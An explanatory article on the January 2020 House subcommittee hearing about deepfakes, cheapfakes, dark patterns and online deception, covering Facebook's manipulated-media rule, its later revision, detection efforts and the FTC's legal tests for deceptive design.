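# The January 2020 House hearing on deepfakes and online deception

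## The hearing and what led to it

A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held the hearing "Americans at Risk: Manipulation and Deception in the Digital Age" on January 8, 2020. Four witnesses told members how people and companies deceive others online, and disagreed about who should address it. The Benton Institute's *Americans at Risk* (2020) lists three topics: fake video, dark patterns, and bots. Fake video covered both deepfakes, which are made or altered with machine learning so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not, and cheapfakes, which mislead without AI, for example by slowing a clip down or cutting away its context. Dark patterns are interface designs that lead users to choices they would not otherwise make, usually to the designer's benefit. Bots are automated accounts that can pass for people on social media.

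The Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Commerce, part of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, held the hearing under its chair, Jan Schakowsky, a Democrat from Illinois. Next TV's *House Takes Deep Dive into Online Fakes*, a trade press report, accurately called the session "informational", because the members had no bill in front of them. According to the printed transcript, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Americans at Risk* (2021), the session ran from 10:32 a.m. to 1:00 p.m., with fourteen Democrats and eight Republicans present. Each questioner got five minutes, so Schakowsky had to cut off one witness who was asking how Facebook planned to find deepfakes.

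One witness, Joan Donovan, led a research project on technology and social change at Harvard's Shorenstein Center. Her team tracked groups that pose online as political campaigns, charities or news organisations, and she and Britt Paris had already argued that cheapfakes were a wider threat than deepfakes. Her written statement, Donovan (2019), in *Americans at Risk*, is dated December 5, 2019. If that date is right, she wrote it a month before Facebook published the rule that was discussed for much of the morning at the hearing.

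Monika Bickert, Facebook's vice president for global policy management, was there to defend that rule. A former federal prosecutor, she had overseen content policies at Facebook (now Meta) for about seven years. She was ill and kept her opening remarks short. Justin (Gus) Hurwitz, a law professor at the University of Nebraska who also worked at the International Center for Law and Economics, knew the law of deceptive practices and was wary of adding to it. Tristan Harris, a former ethicist at Google, had co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. He told the members that he had been a magician as a child and had later studied at Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab. He and Hurwitz disagreed about design. Harris blamed the platforms' whole business model, while Hurwitz warned that rules against bad design would also restrict good design.

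### The Pelosi video

Members kept returning to a seven-month-old clip of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. On May 22, 2019, she gave an interview at a conference in Washington, and within hours someone had posted a version, doctored without AI, in which she seemed to slur her words. FactCheck.org, one of Facebook's fact-checking partners, reported in *Manipulated Video Targeting Pelosi Goes Viral* that the editor had cropped the picture and slowed the footage. The doctored clip lasted 3 minutes and 7 seconds, more than 40 seconds longer than the same passage on C-SPAN, so it played at less than four-fifths of normal speed. Slowing a recording ordinarily lowers the voice as well, but a film teacher whom FactCheck.org consulted heard a swirling noise in the background, typical of software that stretches sound while holding its pitch steady.

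YouTube removed the slowed-down Pelosi video. Twitter left at least one copy up and declined to comment. Facebook kept it but limited its distribution after outside fact-checkers rated it false, and one copy there had still passed 2.5 million views by May 24, according to Ferran, Gallagher and Parkinson (2019), in *Manipulated Nancy Pelosi video may be a sign of things to come*. President Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani shared the slowed-down video and then deleted his post. Trump shared a different video, a Fox Business segment that compiled Pelosi's stumbles at a press conference without distorting them. Accounts often treat the two videos as one, as Beavers (2019) did in *House Intel to take first major deep dive into threat of 'deepfakes'*.

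Bickert went on CNN that week to defend leaving the video up, saying that Facebook told users it was false. Pelosi, unpersuaded, said she no longer believed that Facebook was spreading falsehoods "unwittingly", according to the Associated Press' *Pelosi Slams Facebook for Not Removing Altered Video* (2019). The same story casts some doubt on Bickert's defence, reporting that Facebook placed fact-checks around disputed videos but did not label the videos themselves as false. At the January hearing, Bickert maintained that the company had labelled the clip but conceded that the label could have been clearer.

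Facebook had been slow as well. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in June 2019 that its systems took more than a day to flag the video, although fact-checkers needed less than an hour once they saw it. He called the delay an "execution mistake", Fox News reported. The clip reached most of its audience in its first two days, so a day's delay lost much of the effect a warning could have had. Zuckerberg regretted only the delay, and still did not want Facebook to remove posts merely for being "factually incorrect". According to Fortune (2019), the company was by then considering a separate policy for deepfakes.

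### Earlier hearings and Facebook's announcement

The House Intelligence Committee had already held a hearing on deepfakes on June 13, 2019, three weeks after the Pelosi video. Beavers called it one of the first congressional hearings specifically on the subject. The committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, treated deepfakes as a national security problem. In his opening statement (Schiff, 2019, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"*), he played a cloned voice and a video that put Senator Elizabeth Warren's face on a comedian's body. He asked members to imagine a foreign state releasing a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe. He also described the "liar's dividend", which lets a dishonest person dismiss a genuine recording as fake once the public knows that convincing fakes exist. He said the Pelosi clip was only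 a "cheap fake" but showed how fast such videos spread, and he wanted the companies to have policies in place before the 2020 election.

Intelligence officials had concluded that Russia ran a disinformation campaign on social media during the 2016 election, and in January 2019 they warned that hostile states would probably try deepfakes next. David Doermann, a former official at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, told the committee that "a high school student with a good computer" could now make one. But the members already disagreed about the remedy. Another witness suggested that technology companies should help decide which fakes to take down. The Associated Press' *'Deepfakes' called new election threat, with no easy fix* (2019) reported that the senior Republican, Devin Nunes of California, objected that the companies' filters were biased against conservatives.

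A House Science subcommittee followed with its own hearing on September 26, 2019. The committee's transcript, *Online Imposters and Disinformation* (2020), describes a demonstration of a deepfake in which Michael Waltz, a Republican congressman and former Green Beret, cheered for Navy against Army at football. A computer scientist on the witness panel had made the video with Waltz's consent.

The January hearing was early but not the first, and unlike the others, it had a company rule to debate. Late on Monday, January 6, 2020, The Washington Post reported that Facebook would ban deepfakes, and Facebook confirmed it (Owen, 2020). (Bickert told the subcommittee on Wednesday that the announcement had come "yesterday", but the text reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020) is dated January 6.) The ban covered only AI-made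 video that makes people appear to say things they didn't say, so it would not have applied to the Pelosi clip. Schiff nonetheless thought well of the ban, according to Biometric Update, but Schakowsky did not.

### Deception as a consumer problem

Schakowsky and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, had announced the hearing in a statement quoted by The Daily Dot. They described people making deepfakes to deceive Americans "for their own profit and gain". Their concern was the deception of customers, whereas Schiff's was the deception of voters by foreign intelligence services and internet trolls. Pallone said that people who go online assume that product reviews are real, that accounts belong to humans and that the news is accurate, and he treated all three assumptions as parts of one problem.

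The January hearing's broader scope was only partly new. Mikie Sherrill, who chaired the September hearing, had also mentioned fake reviews on Amazon in passing. The January agenda listed deceptive design and bots as separate topics alongside synthetic video, and the hearing was held by a subcommittee responsible for consumer protection.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Hurwitz told the members that deception is, roughly, a false statement that matters to a consumer's decision and harms the consumer. The agency can bring cases against particular firms, online or off, and write rules. It can also tell Congress when its powers fall short.

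Some of the hearing's examples fit Section 5 well. A shop that buys fake reviews deceives its customers, and the fraudsters Donovan described used Trump's name, image and voice to take millions of dollars from his supporters. A doctored political clip like the Pelosi video is much harder to bring under the law, because whoever posts it may be selling nothing.

Section 230, a provision of the 1996 Communications Decency Act, makes it hard to hold the platform responsible for such a clip because it shields online platforms from most liability for what users post. Someone defamed by a video can sue the user who uploaded it, but a suit against the platform will usually fail. The provision also protects platforms that remove material in good faith. When Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, asked whether Section 230 gave Facebook immunity, Bickert answered that it gave the company "certain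 protections", and that the most important from her standpoint was this freedom to act against abuse.

### The opening statements

Schakowsky said Congress itself had taken a "laissez faire" approach to online deception for a decade while the platforms let it flourish. She said the FTC had lacked the resources, the authority and sometimes the will to act. She wanted shoppers to have the same protections online as in a store. She said Facebook had been "scrambling" to announce its new rule, which she called "wholly inadequate" because it would not have covered the Pelosi video. Bickert confirmed under questioning that the rule would not have applied to the video. Schakowsky's claim that the video had prompted no action from the platform was weaker, since Facebook had reduced its spread, however late. The timing of the announcement does look like scrambling, but Facebook had been working on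 a deepfake policy since at least the previous June.

Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, the subcommittee's senior Republican, compared online deception to the invented and sensational stories that sold Joseph Pulitzer's and William Randolph Hearst's newspapers in the 1890s. Readers lost trust, she said, and the papers had to reform to win it back. She expected innovation and more information to bring a similar change online, with AI helping to catch fakes. The comparison is incomplete because a newspaper could be sued for printing a libel, while Section 230 spares platforms most of that legal pressure.

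She also worried about China, which she said was exporting surveillance technology to governments such as Venezuela's and using it at home against the Uighurs. She feared that if mandates slowed American companies, an authoritarian state would set the rules for AI. She welcomed the discussion of dark patterns but wanted the term defined carefully, so that a ban would not also prohibit the online discounts that people like.

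Pallone (2020), in *Pallone Remarks at Hearing on Online Manipulation & Deception*, gave the most concrete examples of the four. He mentioned films edited to include Nicolas Cage's face and a deepfake that humiliated an Indian journalist while she was reporting on the rape of a child. He pointed out that the technology was most commonly used to make pornography without the subject's consent. His examples of deceptive design were an unsubscribe page whose "stay subscribed" button is bigger and brighter than the other button, and a banner ad with a mark that looks like a stray hair, meant to make people touch the screen. He called the contest between forgers and detectors a "technological arms race" in which improvements on one side lead to improvements on the other. He then asked how common these techniques were and how much they changed what people do. Donovan later told him that researchers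 could not get enough data from the platforms for a full picture.

Greg Walden of Oregon, the senior Republican on the full committee, argued that hearings could themselves fix problems. When Walden was chairman, Zuckerberg had testified before the committee for about five and a half hours. A colleague had pressed Zuckerberg about Facebook ads for opioids without a prescription, and Walden recalled that the ads were gone before Zuckerberg reached the airport. Walden also admitted that members of Congress "yell" at companies both for removing things the members like and for leaving up things they don't. Walden, who has a journalism degree, said the First Amendment protects even inaccurate speech, but he warned that "we are prepared to act" if companies did not deal with clear harms.

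The parties disagreed less than their rhetoric suggested. Nobody on either side denied that online deception was getting worse. Walden said that Section 230 was something "we need to revise", which went at least as far as anything Schakowsky said about it in her opening. McMorris Rodgers praised the FTC for using Section 5 against online fraud, and in closing she urged everyone to follow the agency's event on voice cloning on January 28. Next TV's reporter saw a shared belief that companies this large needed some kind of restraint, and a split over whether it should come from the government or the companies themselves. That is a big difference, and Schakowsky said in closing that self-regulation had failed and that the government "does need to respond."

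### The press

Few people watched the hearing. Trump spoke live that same morning about Iran's retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and Griswold (2020) wrote in *Deepfakes and Other Disinformation* that the hearing "got lost" while the country waited to learn whether it was going to war. The reporters who did cover it mostly wrote about Facebook. The Hill's story, which the Election Law Blog excerpted, described Bickert facing tough questions from sceptical lawmakers, and Broadband Breakfast's *House Democrats Grill Facebook Witness, Tech Officials on Social Media Disinformation* (2020) gave a similar account.

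Griswold was unimpressed by nearly everyone. He wrote that both party leaders on the subcommittee stumbled through their prepared remarks. The chair faulted the companies, and Republicans did not want companies or government judging truth, which in his view left only the consumer responsible. He made an exception for the exchanges about what existing agencies could already do. Nextgov's *Experts Recommend Expanding Agencies' Authorities to Combat Online Deception* (2020) featured those exchanges in its headline.

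## Deepfakes, cheapfakes and Facebook's new rule

The rule that Facebook announced two days before the hearing covered a narrow class of video. Bickert (2020), in *Testimony of Monika Bickert*, wrote that the company would remove a video that met all of these conditions:

- Someone edited or synthesised it with artificial intelligence or deep learning, the type of machine learning behind most deepfakes.
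- An average person would not notice the alteration.
- An average person would come away believing that the subject said words they did not say.

The rule exempted parody, satire and videos edited only to omit words or change their order. The full text, which Meta (2020) published among its Community Standards (the rules on what users may post), also allowed adjustments for clarity or quality. The rule applied only to video, and a video had to meet every condition to be removed. The text joins the condition about words to the condition about AI with a capitalised "AND". The news site Rappler wrongly presented the conditions as separate grounds for removal and reported that Facebook was also banning manipulated photographs.

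### Testing the rule on five videos

Members and witnesses brought up five videos, some real and some hypothetical, that make a good test of the rule.

| Video | AI editing? | Hard to notice? | False words? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nancy Pelosi, slowed down | No | Yes, for many viewers | No | Outside the rule |
| Joe Biden, clipped | No | Yes | No | Outside the rule |
| Any video with only the image altered | Possibly | Possibly | No | Outside the rule |
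| Synthetic nude of a celebrity | Yes | Possibly | No | Outside the rule, but the nudity ban applies |
| Jordan Peele's Barack Obama | Yes | At first | Yes | Probably exempt as satire |

The new rule would probably not have removed any of them.

The slowed Pelosi video met neither the rule's AI condition nor its condition about words. Pelosi had said everything in it, and the editor changed only how she seemed to say it. Schakowsky asked about the AI condition just before she brought up the video, as if that condition were the obstacle, but the video would have stayed up even if Facebook had extended the rule to every editing method.

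The Biden clip was newer. Donovan (2019), in *Statement of Joan Donovan, PhD*, called it "last week's" video, so the date on her statement, December 5, 2019, must be wrong. She probably finished it days before the hearing. Someone had cut genuine footage so that Biden seemed to endorse a white supremacist talking point. Platforms refused to take the clip down, she wrote, and millions saw it. Biden had said the words, but the editor misled viewers by leaving out the rest. Facebook's rule explicitly exempted this kind of edit.

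The exemption for splicing is easier to defend than it looks, because news reports and campaign ads routinely cut footage and drop words. To ban misleading cuts, Facebook would have to judge each time whether the missing words changed the meaning, and politicians often complain that opponents have quoted them out of context.

It is harder to see why the rule covered only false speech. Schakowsky asked whether it left out videos in which only the image was altered, and Bickert confirmed that it did. Schakowsky said she didn't understand why Facebook should treat fake audio differently from fake images, but turned to another witness before Bickert could reply. Bickert gave no reason in her written testimony either. The gap was serious, because Facebook's rule would not have covered even a convincing forgery of the bribery video Schiff imagined if the candidate in it said nothing.

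Bickert herself gave the example of the celebrity nude, to show that Facebook's older rules already covered some deepfakes. If Donovan's figures are right, they covered most of them. Donovan cited a 2019 report by Henry Ajder and colleagues at Deeptrace, a deepfake detection company, according to which 96% of deepfakes were pornographic, mostly targeting women. Facebook already banned pornography, so the new rule mattered only for the remaining 4% or so, and only for those that made someone appear to say something they hadn't said. The rule still has a purpose, because the 96% is a share of videos, and one convincing fake of a candidate on the eve of an election could do more political damage than thousands of obscure ones.

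Peele's video came closest to meeting the conditions. Peele, an actor and director, had made a deepfake in which Obama appears to insult President Trump, and Pallone mentioned it in his opening statement as an example of how far manipulation had gone. It used AI and made Obama appear to say things he hadn't said. But Peele appears on screen partway through to reveal that the video is fake, and he made it as a warning about such videos. If someone cut the reveal and posted the rest as real, that version would probably meet every condition.

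### What happened to everything else

Facebook had other ways to deal with videos that the new rule did not cover. It removed posts that broke its other rules, such as the bans on nudity and on attempts to suppress voting, and it removed content posted by networks of fake accounts. Outside organisations in its third-party fact-checking programme could rate other false content. The programme had more than 50 partners, working in over 40 languages.

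Bickert described how the programme worked. Software looked for signs that a post might be false, such as comments expressing disbelief. Users could also report posts, and fact-checkers could choose posts themselves. The fact-checkers used tools such as reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture, and consulted technical experts or government agencies. If they rated a video false or partly false, Facebook showed it to fewer people and refused to run it as an ad. If they rated it false, Facebook also covered it with a warning screen, warned anyone who tried to share it and notified people who already had. Pages that repeatedly posted false material were shown to fewer people and eventually lost the ability to advertise or earn money on Facebook, though they could reverse these penalties by stopping.

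Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, asked why Facebook wouldn't take the Pelosi video down. Bickert answered that if something was going to be in the public discourse, people should have the information to assess it. Hyperallergic's *Critics Say Facebook's Measures to Limit Manipulated Videos Are Insufficient* (2020) quoted a related argument from her announcement, in which she wrote that a video Facebook removed would still be available elsewhere online, whereas a labelled copy on Facebook would at least tell viewers that it was false.

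This is a reasonable argument for labels, but it applies equally to deepfakes, which Facebook had just decided to remove. A deepfake removed from Facebook also survives elsewhere, and a label would inform its viewers too. Bickert said in written testimony that the rule was meant for "the most sophisticated attempts to mislead people". Sophisticated fakes may well be harder to detect, but viewers don't need to detect a fake themselves once a warning screen covers it.

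Fact-checking also had a problem of scale. Bickert wrote that people shared hundreds of millions of pieces of content on Facebook each week, which comes to millions for each partner. Fact-checking therefore depended almost entirely on which posts the software sent to partners, and how soon. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked how long Facebook took on average to act after someone posted a video. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's transcript, Bickert said that it depended, and that the effect was instant when fact-checkers rated something on their own initiative. Her answer left out the time before fact-checkers find a video, which is when Facebook had lost a day with the Pelosi video. Harris then told McNerney that the fact-checkers were "massively understaffed, underfunded" and that many were leaving the programme, and Bickert did not get a chance to respond.

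Politicians had more freedom than other users. Facebook could leave up a post that broke its rules if it judged the post newsworthy, and it automatically treated everything politicians posted as newsworthy, according to a press report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook's new policy on misleading information excludes content posted by politician* (2020). Favouring politicians was odd because candidates have an obvious motive to spread damaging videos of their opponents.

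### Which is the wider threat?

Donovan called deepfakes an immediate "identity threat" and said the prevalence of pornography raised troubling questions about harassment and consent. But she considered cheapfakes the wider threat. Anyone with basic editing software could have made the Biden clip, for example, and platforms had little basis for removing it because the footage was real.

Donovan also argued that a cheapfake can do harm even when few people believe it. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, asked her about the national security implications, and she said that one of the most effective political uses of a cheapfake was to pull the whole media narrative towards a false claim. Hundreds of newsrooms had disputed the Biden clip. The coverage made people curious, and those who searched for the clip found the groups that were spreading it. If that is right, fact-checking can do harm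 too, because a public correction also draws attention to the video.

Schakowsky asked Donovan whether there was any reason to treat deepfakes and cheapfakes differently. Donovan's answer was milder than her written statement. She said she could understand having separate policies, but that platforms enforced their rules on cheapfakes so unevenly that copies of the same misleading clip remained in several places.

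Schakowsky also put into the record a letter from Jeffrey Westling, a technology policy fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Westling (2020) argued that deepfakes were only the latest in a long line of tools for deception. He wrote that society would adapt to them without much help and that the harm would shrink over time. He warned that an overreaction could restrict the technology's good uses and draw attention away from cruder disinformation, which he thought better exploited the reasons people trust and share things.

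Westling and Donovan both thought cruder fakes were a bigger problem than deepfakes, but they disagreed about what to do. Donovan wanted the government to intervene, while Westling mostly wanted it to hold back, although he accepted that some harm would occur and that Congress might have a role in limiting it.

His prediction that people will adapt is plausible for political video, but people who learn to doubt fake videos may also doubt real ones. Harris told the subcommittee that nobody had to use a deepfake for people to start saying that a video must be fake, which is the "liar's dividend" Schiff had described in June. The prediction is much weaker for pornography, because a pornographic video that uses a woman's face can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake.

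Later evidence from elections mostly supports the point Donovan and Westling agreed on. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 deepfakes from elections around the world in 2024. They found that half were not meant to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the finding may not hold for later elections. It also covers only political deepfakes, which have always been a minority.

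### Effect, intent and the average person

Bickert gave two different accounts of whether the rule depended on intent. She first confirmed Pallone's paraphrase, that it covered AI-manipulated videos that are "intended to mislead" and are not parody or satire. Later, when Clarke asked whether the rule should focus on a deepfake's intent or its subject matter, Bickert replied that intent was often difficult to tell, so the definition was based on the effect on the viewer. The written rule supports her answer to Clarke, because it does not mention intent.

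Judging videos by their effect makes sense for a company that usually knows little about who made them or why. It also covers people who share a fake believing it is real. But the exemption for satire still requires some judgment of intent, because whether a video is satire depends partly on what its maker was trying to do. Clarke had also asked how Facebook would tell Hollywood's deepfakes from malicious ones. Bickert spoke about working with industry and academics on common definitions but did not fully answer the question.

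A test based on a video's effect must also specify the viewer. Larry Bucshon, an Indiana Republican who worried about companies deciding what was true, asked who "the average person" was. Bickert said Facebook had discussed exactly this kind of question with more than 50 experts, but she did not offer a definition.

Bucshon said he was playing devil's advocate, but he had found a real weakness in Facebook's standard. Facebook had more than two billion users in countries with different languages, politics and familiarity with video editing, and a clip that looks absurd to one user may convince another. American consumer law has a similar standard, based on how a reasonable consumer would understand a claim. But courts explain in public how they applied it, and later courts can follow or correct them, while Facebook's reviewers applied their standard mostly in private. Bickert told Bucshon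 that people could dispute a fact-checker's rating by going to the fact-checker directly. Bucshon wanted that process to be simple enough for an ordinary person in southwest Indiana to use without a lawyer.

### Finding deepfakes

Facebook could remove only the deepfakes it found, and Donovan told Schakowsky that there was "no consistent detection mechanism" for them. In her written statement, Donovan warned that skilful deepfakes could fool even the most advanced detectors. Bickert said that Facebook used both people and technology to assess whether someone had manipulated a video, but she gave no figures for how well this worked.

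The company was trying to improve detection through a public contest, the Deepfake Detection Challenge. Its partners included Microsoft, Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, the BBC and several universities. Bickert explained that researchers lacked good data to train and compare their detectors, so Facebook worked with an outside vendor to build a new collection of videos featuring consenting participants. Entrants trained their software on the collection and competed on a public leaderboard for prizes. The Partnership on AI, a group of companies and civil society organisations, oversaw the contest through a committee that included Facebook.

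Facebook published the results in June 2020. The best entry was right about 83% of the time on the public test videos, but only about 65% of the time on a set the entrants had never seen. Half of the videos in the unseen set were genuine, so guessing would have scored 50%. The drop suggests that the software had partly learned the quirks of its training videos and would do worse on fakes made by other methods. Donovan's doubts about detection were justified, at least at the time. Even a perfect detector of this kind would have missed the Pelosi and Biden clips, which contained no AI editing.

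### How the rule ended

The rule lasted about four and a half years, and another video of Biden helped to end it. Someone had altered real footage so that he appeared to touch his adult granddaughter's chest inappropriately, and a user posted it in May 2023 with a caption calling him a "pedophile". Meta left it up, and the case went to the Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's content decisions.

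On February 5, 2024, the Board agreed that the video did not break the rule. It met none of the rule's conditions, since its maker had not used AI, it showed Biden doing something rather than saying something, and the alteration was obvious. But the Board criticized the rule itself, calling the policy "incoherent, lacking in persuasive justification", according to Axios' *Oversight board urges Meta to revise its policy on manipulated media* (2024). Atlanta Black Star's *Meta’s Oversight Board Blasts Facebook Policy Allowing Altered Clip of Biden* (2024) reported that the Board also objected to Meta's focus on how people made a video instead of on the specific harms it wanted to prevent, such as harm to elections.

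Schakowsky had made much the same complaints four years earlier. The Board asked Meta to cover audio as well as video, false depictions of what people did as well as what they said, and edits made by any method. But the Oversight Board's *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy* recounts that it also told Meta to label manipulated media that broke no other rule instead of removing it. In effect, the Board applied to deepfakes the argument for labels that Bickert had used for the Pelosi video.

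Meta accepted most of this in April 2024. Bickert, who was still in charge of content policy, wrote the announcement and agreed with the Board that the existing approach was "too narrow", according to Geek News Central's *Meta Announces Approach To Labeling AI-Generated Content* (2024). The company had been reconsidering its policies since the spring of 2023. According to Meta's *Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media*, the company would start labelling AI-generated content in May 2024 and, in July, stop removing videos solely under the old rule.

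The new labels still depended largely on how someone had made a video. Meta would mark content "Made with AI" when it detected technical signs of AI or when the user disclosed it, and a video that was only slowed down or clipped would meet neither condition. Meta could also add a more prominent label to any altered media that carried a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. Otherwise, it still left cheapfakes to fact-checkers, who could reduce a video's reach by rating it "Altered".

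In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States, and the programme ended there that April. Its replacement, Community Notes, relies on users to write and rate corrections, and Meta said that a note would not reduce a post's distribution. Fact-checkers therefore no longer reviewed American posts like the Pelosi video for Meta. When subcommittee members asked about that video, Bickert had repeatedly cited fact-checking as the safeguard.

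## Dark patterns and the limits of persuasion

Harry Brignull, a British interface designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for designs that trick people into doing things they wouldn't otherwise do. *Written Testimony of Justin (Gus) Hurwitz* (2020) quotes Brignull's definition but opens with a much broader one: "using design to prompt desired (if not necessarily desirable) behavior".

The broader version doesn't require a trick, so it covers most ordinary selling. Hurwitz's examples include the sweets beside a supermarket till, the car salesman who "consults" a manager nobody sees, and the contractor who won't quote a price by phone because it's easier to persuade the customer in person. He also included NPR, the American public radio network, which prefers donations of $10 a month to $120 once a year because few people get round to cancelling. If all of these are dark patterns,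 a law against dark patterns would ban much ordinary selling. Hurwitz told members that the term was "itself a dark pattern", since it makes people think of the practice as sinister before they have looked at it.

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) sorts designs more finely, by whether they burden one choice more than another, hide their own influence, create a false belief, withhold information or remove options. These criteria distinguish the hearing's examples quite well. Pallone's unsubscribe page, with its oversized "stay subscribed" button, burdens one choice without creating a false belief. The fake hair on a phone advert, which Hurwitz traced to a shoe retailer, is deceptive because customers swiped to clear the hair off the screen and landed on the shop's website. A countdown timer is deceptive only if the deadline is false.

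Autoplay, which starts the next video without asking, fits the description of deception least well. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, called it a manipulative design technique, but it makes no false claim and viewers can see it working.

### How common they are and how well they work

Hurwitz cited one study to show that companies use dark patterns and another to show that the patterns can work.

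For the first point he used a study by Mathur and colleagues, most of whom worked at Princeton. They wrote software that found a product, put it in the cart and went to the checkout, as a shopper would. It collected 53,180 product pages from 11,286 English-language shopping sites and split them into about 13 million pieces of text. The software then grouped similar pieces so that the researchers could check them for suspicious wording. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or about one site in nine. The most common were low-stock messages (632), countdown timers (393) and notices about what other shoppers were doing (313). Another 169 were "confirmshaming", in which the shopper can refuse an offer only by clicking something like "No thanks, I like paying full price".

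The true number was certainly higher, because the software searched only for text and would usually have missed a button that was just bigger and brighter than the one next to it. It also reached the checkout on only 66 of 100 test pages.

But the count includes honest messages too. To find the false timers, the researchers sent their software back to the sites every four hours for five days. They judged 157 of the 393 timers deceptive, because the timer restarted with the same offer or ran out while the offer continued. They could show only 17 of the 632 low-stock messages to be false. They identified 234 deceptive patterns, about 13% of the total, although they could not check messages that a shop generated on its own servers. A shop that truthfully says it has three pairs of shoes left gives the buyer useful information, and it seems odd to count it alongside a shop that invents the number.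 Mathur and colleagues excluded ordinary persuasion such as product photographs and free returns, but they included true stock notices because these create a sense of urgency that buyers may not notice.

For the second point, Hurwitz cited an experiment by Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz of the University of Chicago. They asked a representative sample of Americans about privacy, then presented them with a seemingly real offer of an identity theft protection plan that would charge a monthly fee after a free period. The control group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw acceptance marked as "recommended" and had to click through extra screens to decline, including one that made them say they did not want to protect their data. A third group faced all this and then had to sit through pages about identity theft before they could decline.

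In the control group, 11.3% accepted, compared with 25.8% of those shown mild dark patterns and 41.9% of those shown aggressive ones. Hurwitz wrongly reported that people shown dark patterns were "228%-371% more likely" to buy. The mild group's rate was 228% of the control group's and the aggressive group's was 371% of it, so the increases were 128% and 271%, which are still large. However, nobody paid, and some who accepted might have cancelled before the first bill.

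Luguri and Strahilevitz also found that the aggressive version annoyed people while the mild version did not. A company using the mild version can more than double its sign-ups without making customers noticeably angrier, so customers may not punish it for manipulating them.

### Hurwitz's case for caution

Hurwitz starts from the claim that all design influences people. Wherever a web page puts its buttons, some choices will be easier than others, so there is no neutral layout for a regulator to require.

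He then argued that good and bad designs use the same techniques. He showed members an image whose typing errors most readers miss until the text points them out. A company could use that trick to hide a term in a contract or to draw attention to a term people tend to overlook. A reminder about an abandoned shopping cart annoys one customer but helps another who thought the order had gone through. A rule that bans the technique therefore also bans its helpful uses.

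Some apparent dark patterns may also be accidents. A page built for a desktop computer can unintentionally hide the "decline" button on a phone. Hurwitz compared this with the control room at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a confusing indicator light misled the staff during the 1979 accident. Clumsy menus can be accidental, but the worst practices are deliberate. Mathur and colleagues found shops using random number generators to tell customers how many people were "currently viewing" a product. Hurwitz accepted that knowingly giving customers false information was inexcusable.

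Hurwitz's next premise, that the harm is uncertain, was more reasonable in 2020 than it may sound. Researchers had counted dark patterns and measured their effect on one fictional purchase, but had hardly begun to measure how much they harmed real consumers. He also cited research in which changing the disclosures required of mortgage lenders had little effect on what people borrowed, and suggested that dark patterns might likewise matter only in small transactions. This doesn't follow, because an obstacle to cancelling can trap a subscriber even if a disclosure doesn't help a borrower. Small charges also add up when millions of people pay them.

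He also thought the market was already dealing with the problem, and he gave two good examples. Browsers had started blocking pop-up windows, and Google had stopped placing ads on sites that opened hidden windows behind the page. He also reported that 27 of the top 30 Google results for "dark patterns" condemned them, which is weak evidence, since people who approve of a practice rarely call it by an insulting name. Mathur and colleagues found that popular shopping sites were more likely to use dark patterns than obscure ones. This suggests that competition wasn't driving the patterns out, though it doesn't prove that they made the sites popular.

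Hurwitz therefore concluded that the FTC should use its existing powers before Congress gave it new ones, because the limits of its authority were untested and Congress needed to know them before it wrote a law. When McMorris Rodgers asked whether the agency was doing enough, he replied that he would "love to see the FTC do more", particularly by writing rules and going to court.

### The tests for deception and unfairness

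Those powers come mainly from Section 5, which has separate tests for deception and unfairness. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and the misleading part is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does. The FTC may presume that an express claim is material. Under its 1983 policy statement, it need only show that a false express claim is likely to mislead people. Hurwitz overstated the requirement when he wrote that the FTC need only show that some consumer made a purchase they otherwise wouldn't have.

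A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. A practice can be unfair even if no one said anything false. A small injury to each person can count as substantial if many people are injured.

Mathur and colleagues found a countdown timer on JustFab, a fashion site, that gave shoppers 60 minutes to claim an offer that was still available when the time ran out. The timer easily meets the test for deception, because a reasonable shopper would believe the deadline and deadlines are meant to influence the decision to buy. Unfairness is harder to prove because someone who got the clothes at the advertised price may not have suffered much injury, even though shoppers cannot tell that the deadline is false and a false deadline benefits no customer.

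Pallone's "stay subscribed" button would probably be legal under both tests. It contains no false statement, a few unwanted emails are a slight injury, and the reader can avoid them by looking for the smaller button. Hurwitz was therefore right that existing law already covered the worst dark patterns, but it did not cover everything that members complained about.

### The supermarket question

Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican and former retailer, said he could see deepfakes and cheapfakes as "somewhat black and white" but that dark patterns looked grey to him. He had grown up with the Piggly Wiggly grocery chain and had always heard, though he couldn't confirm it, that the name came from customers having to wiggle through the whole shop before they could leave. He also mentioned the goods beside the till, which tempt people into impulse purchases, though a shopper who gets home without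 batteries may regret not buying them. He asked how to tell what is harmful from what is beneficial.

Hurwitz answered that lies, unlike nudges, were easy to identify. He wanted the law on nudges to require proof that the design had caused some harm. Harris answered that the supermarket was the wrong comparison.

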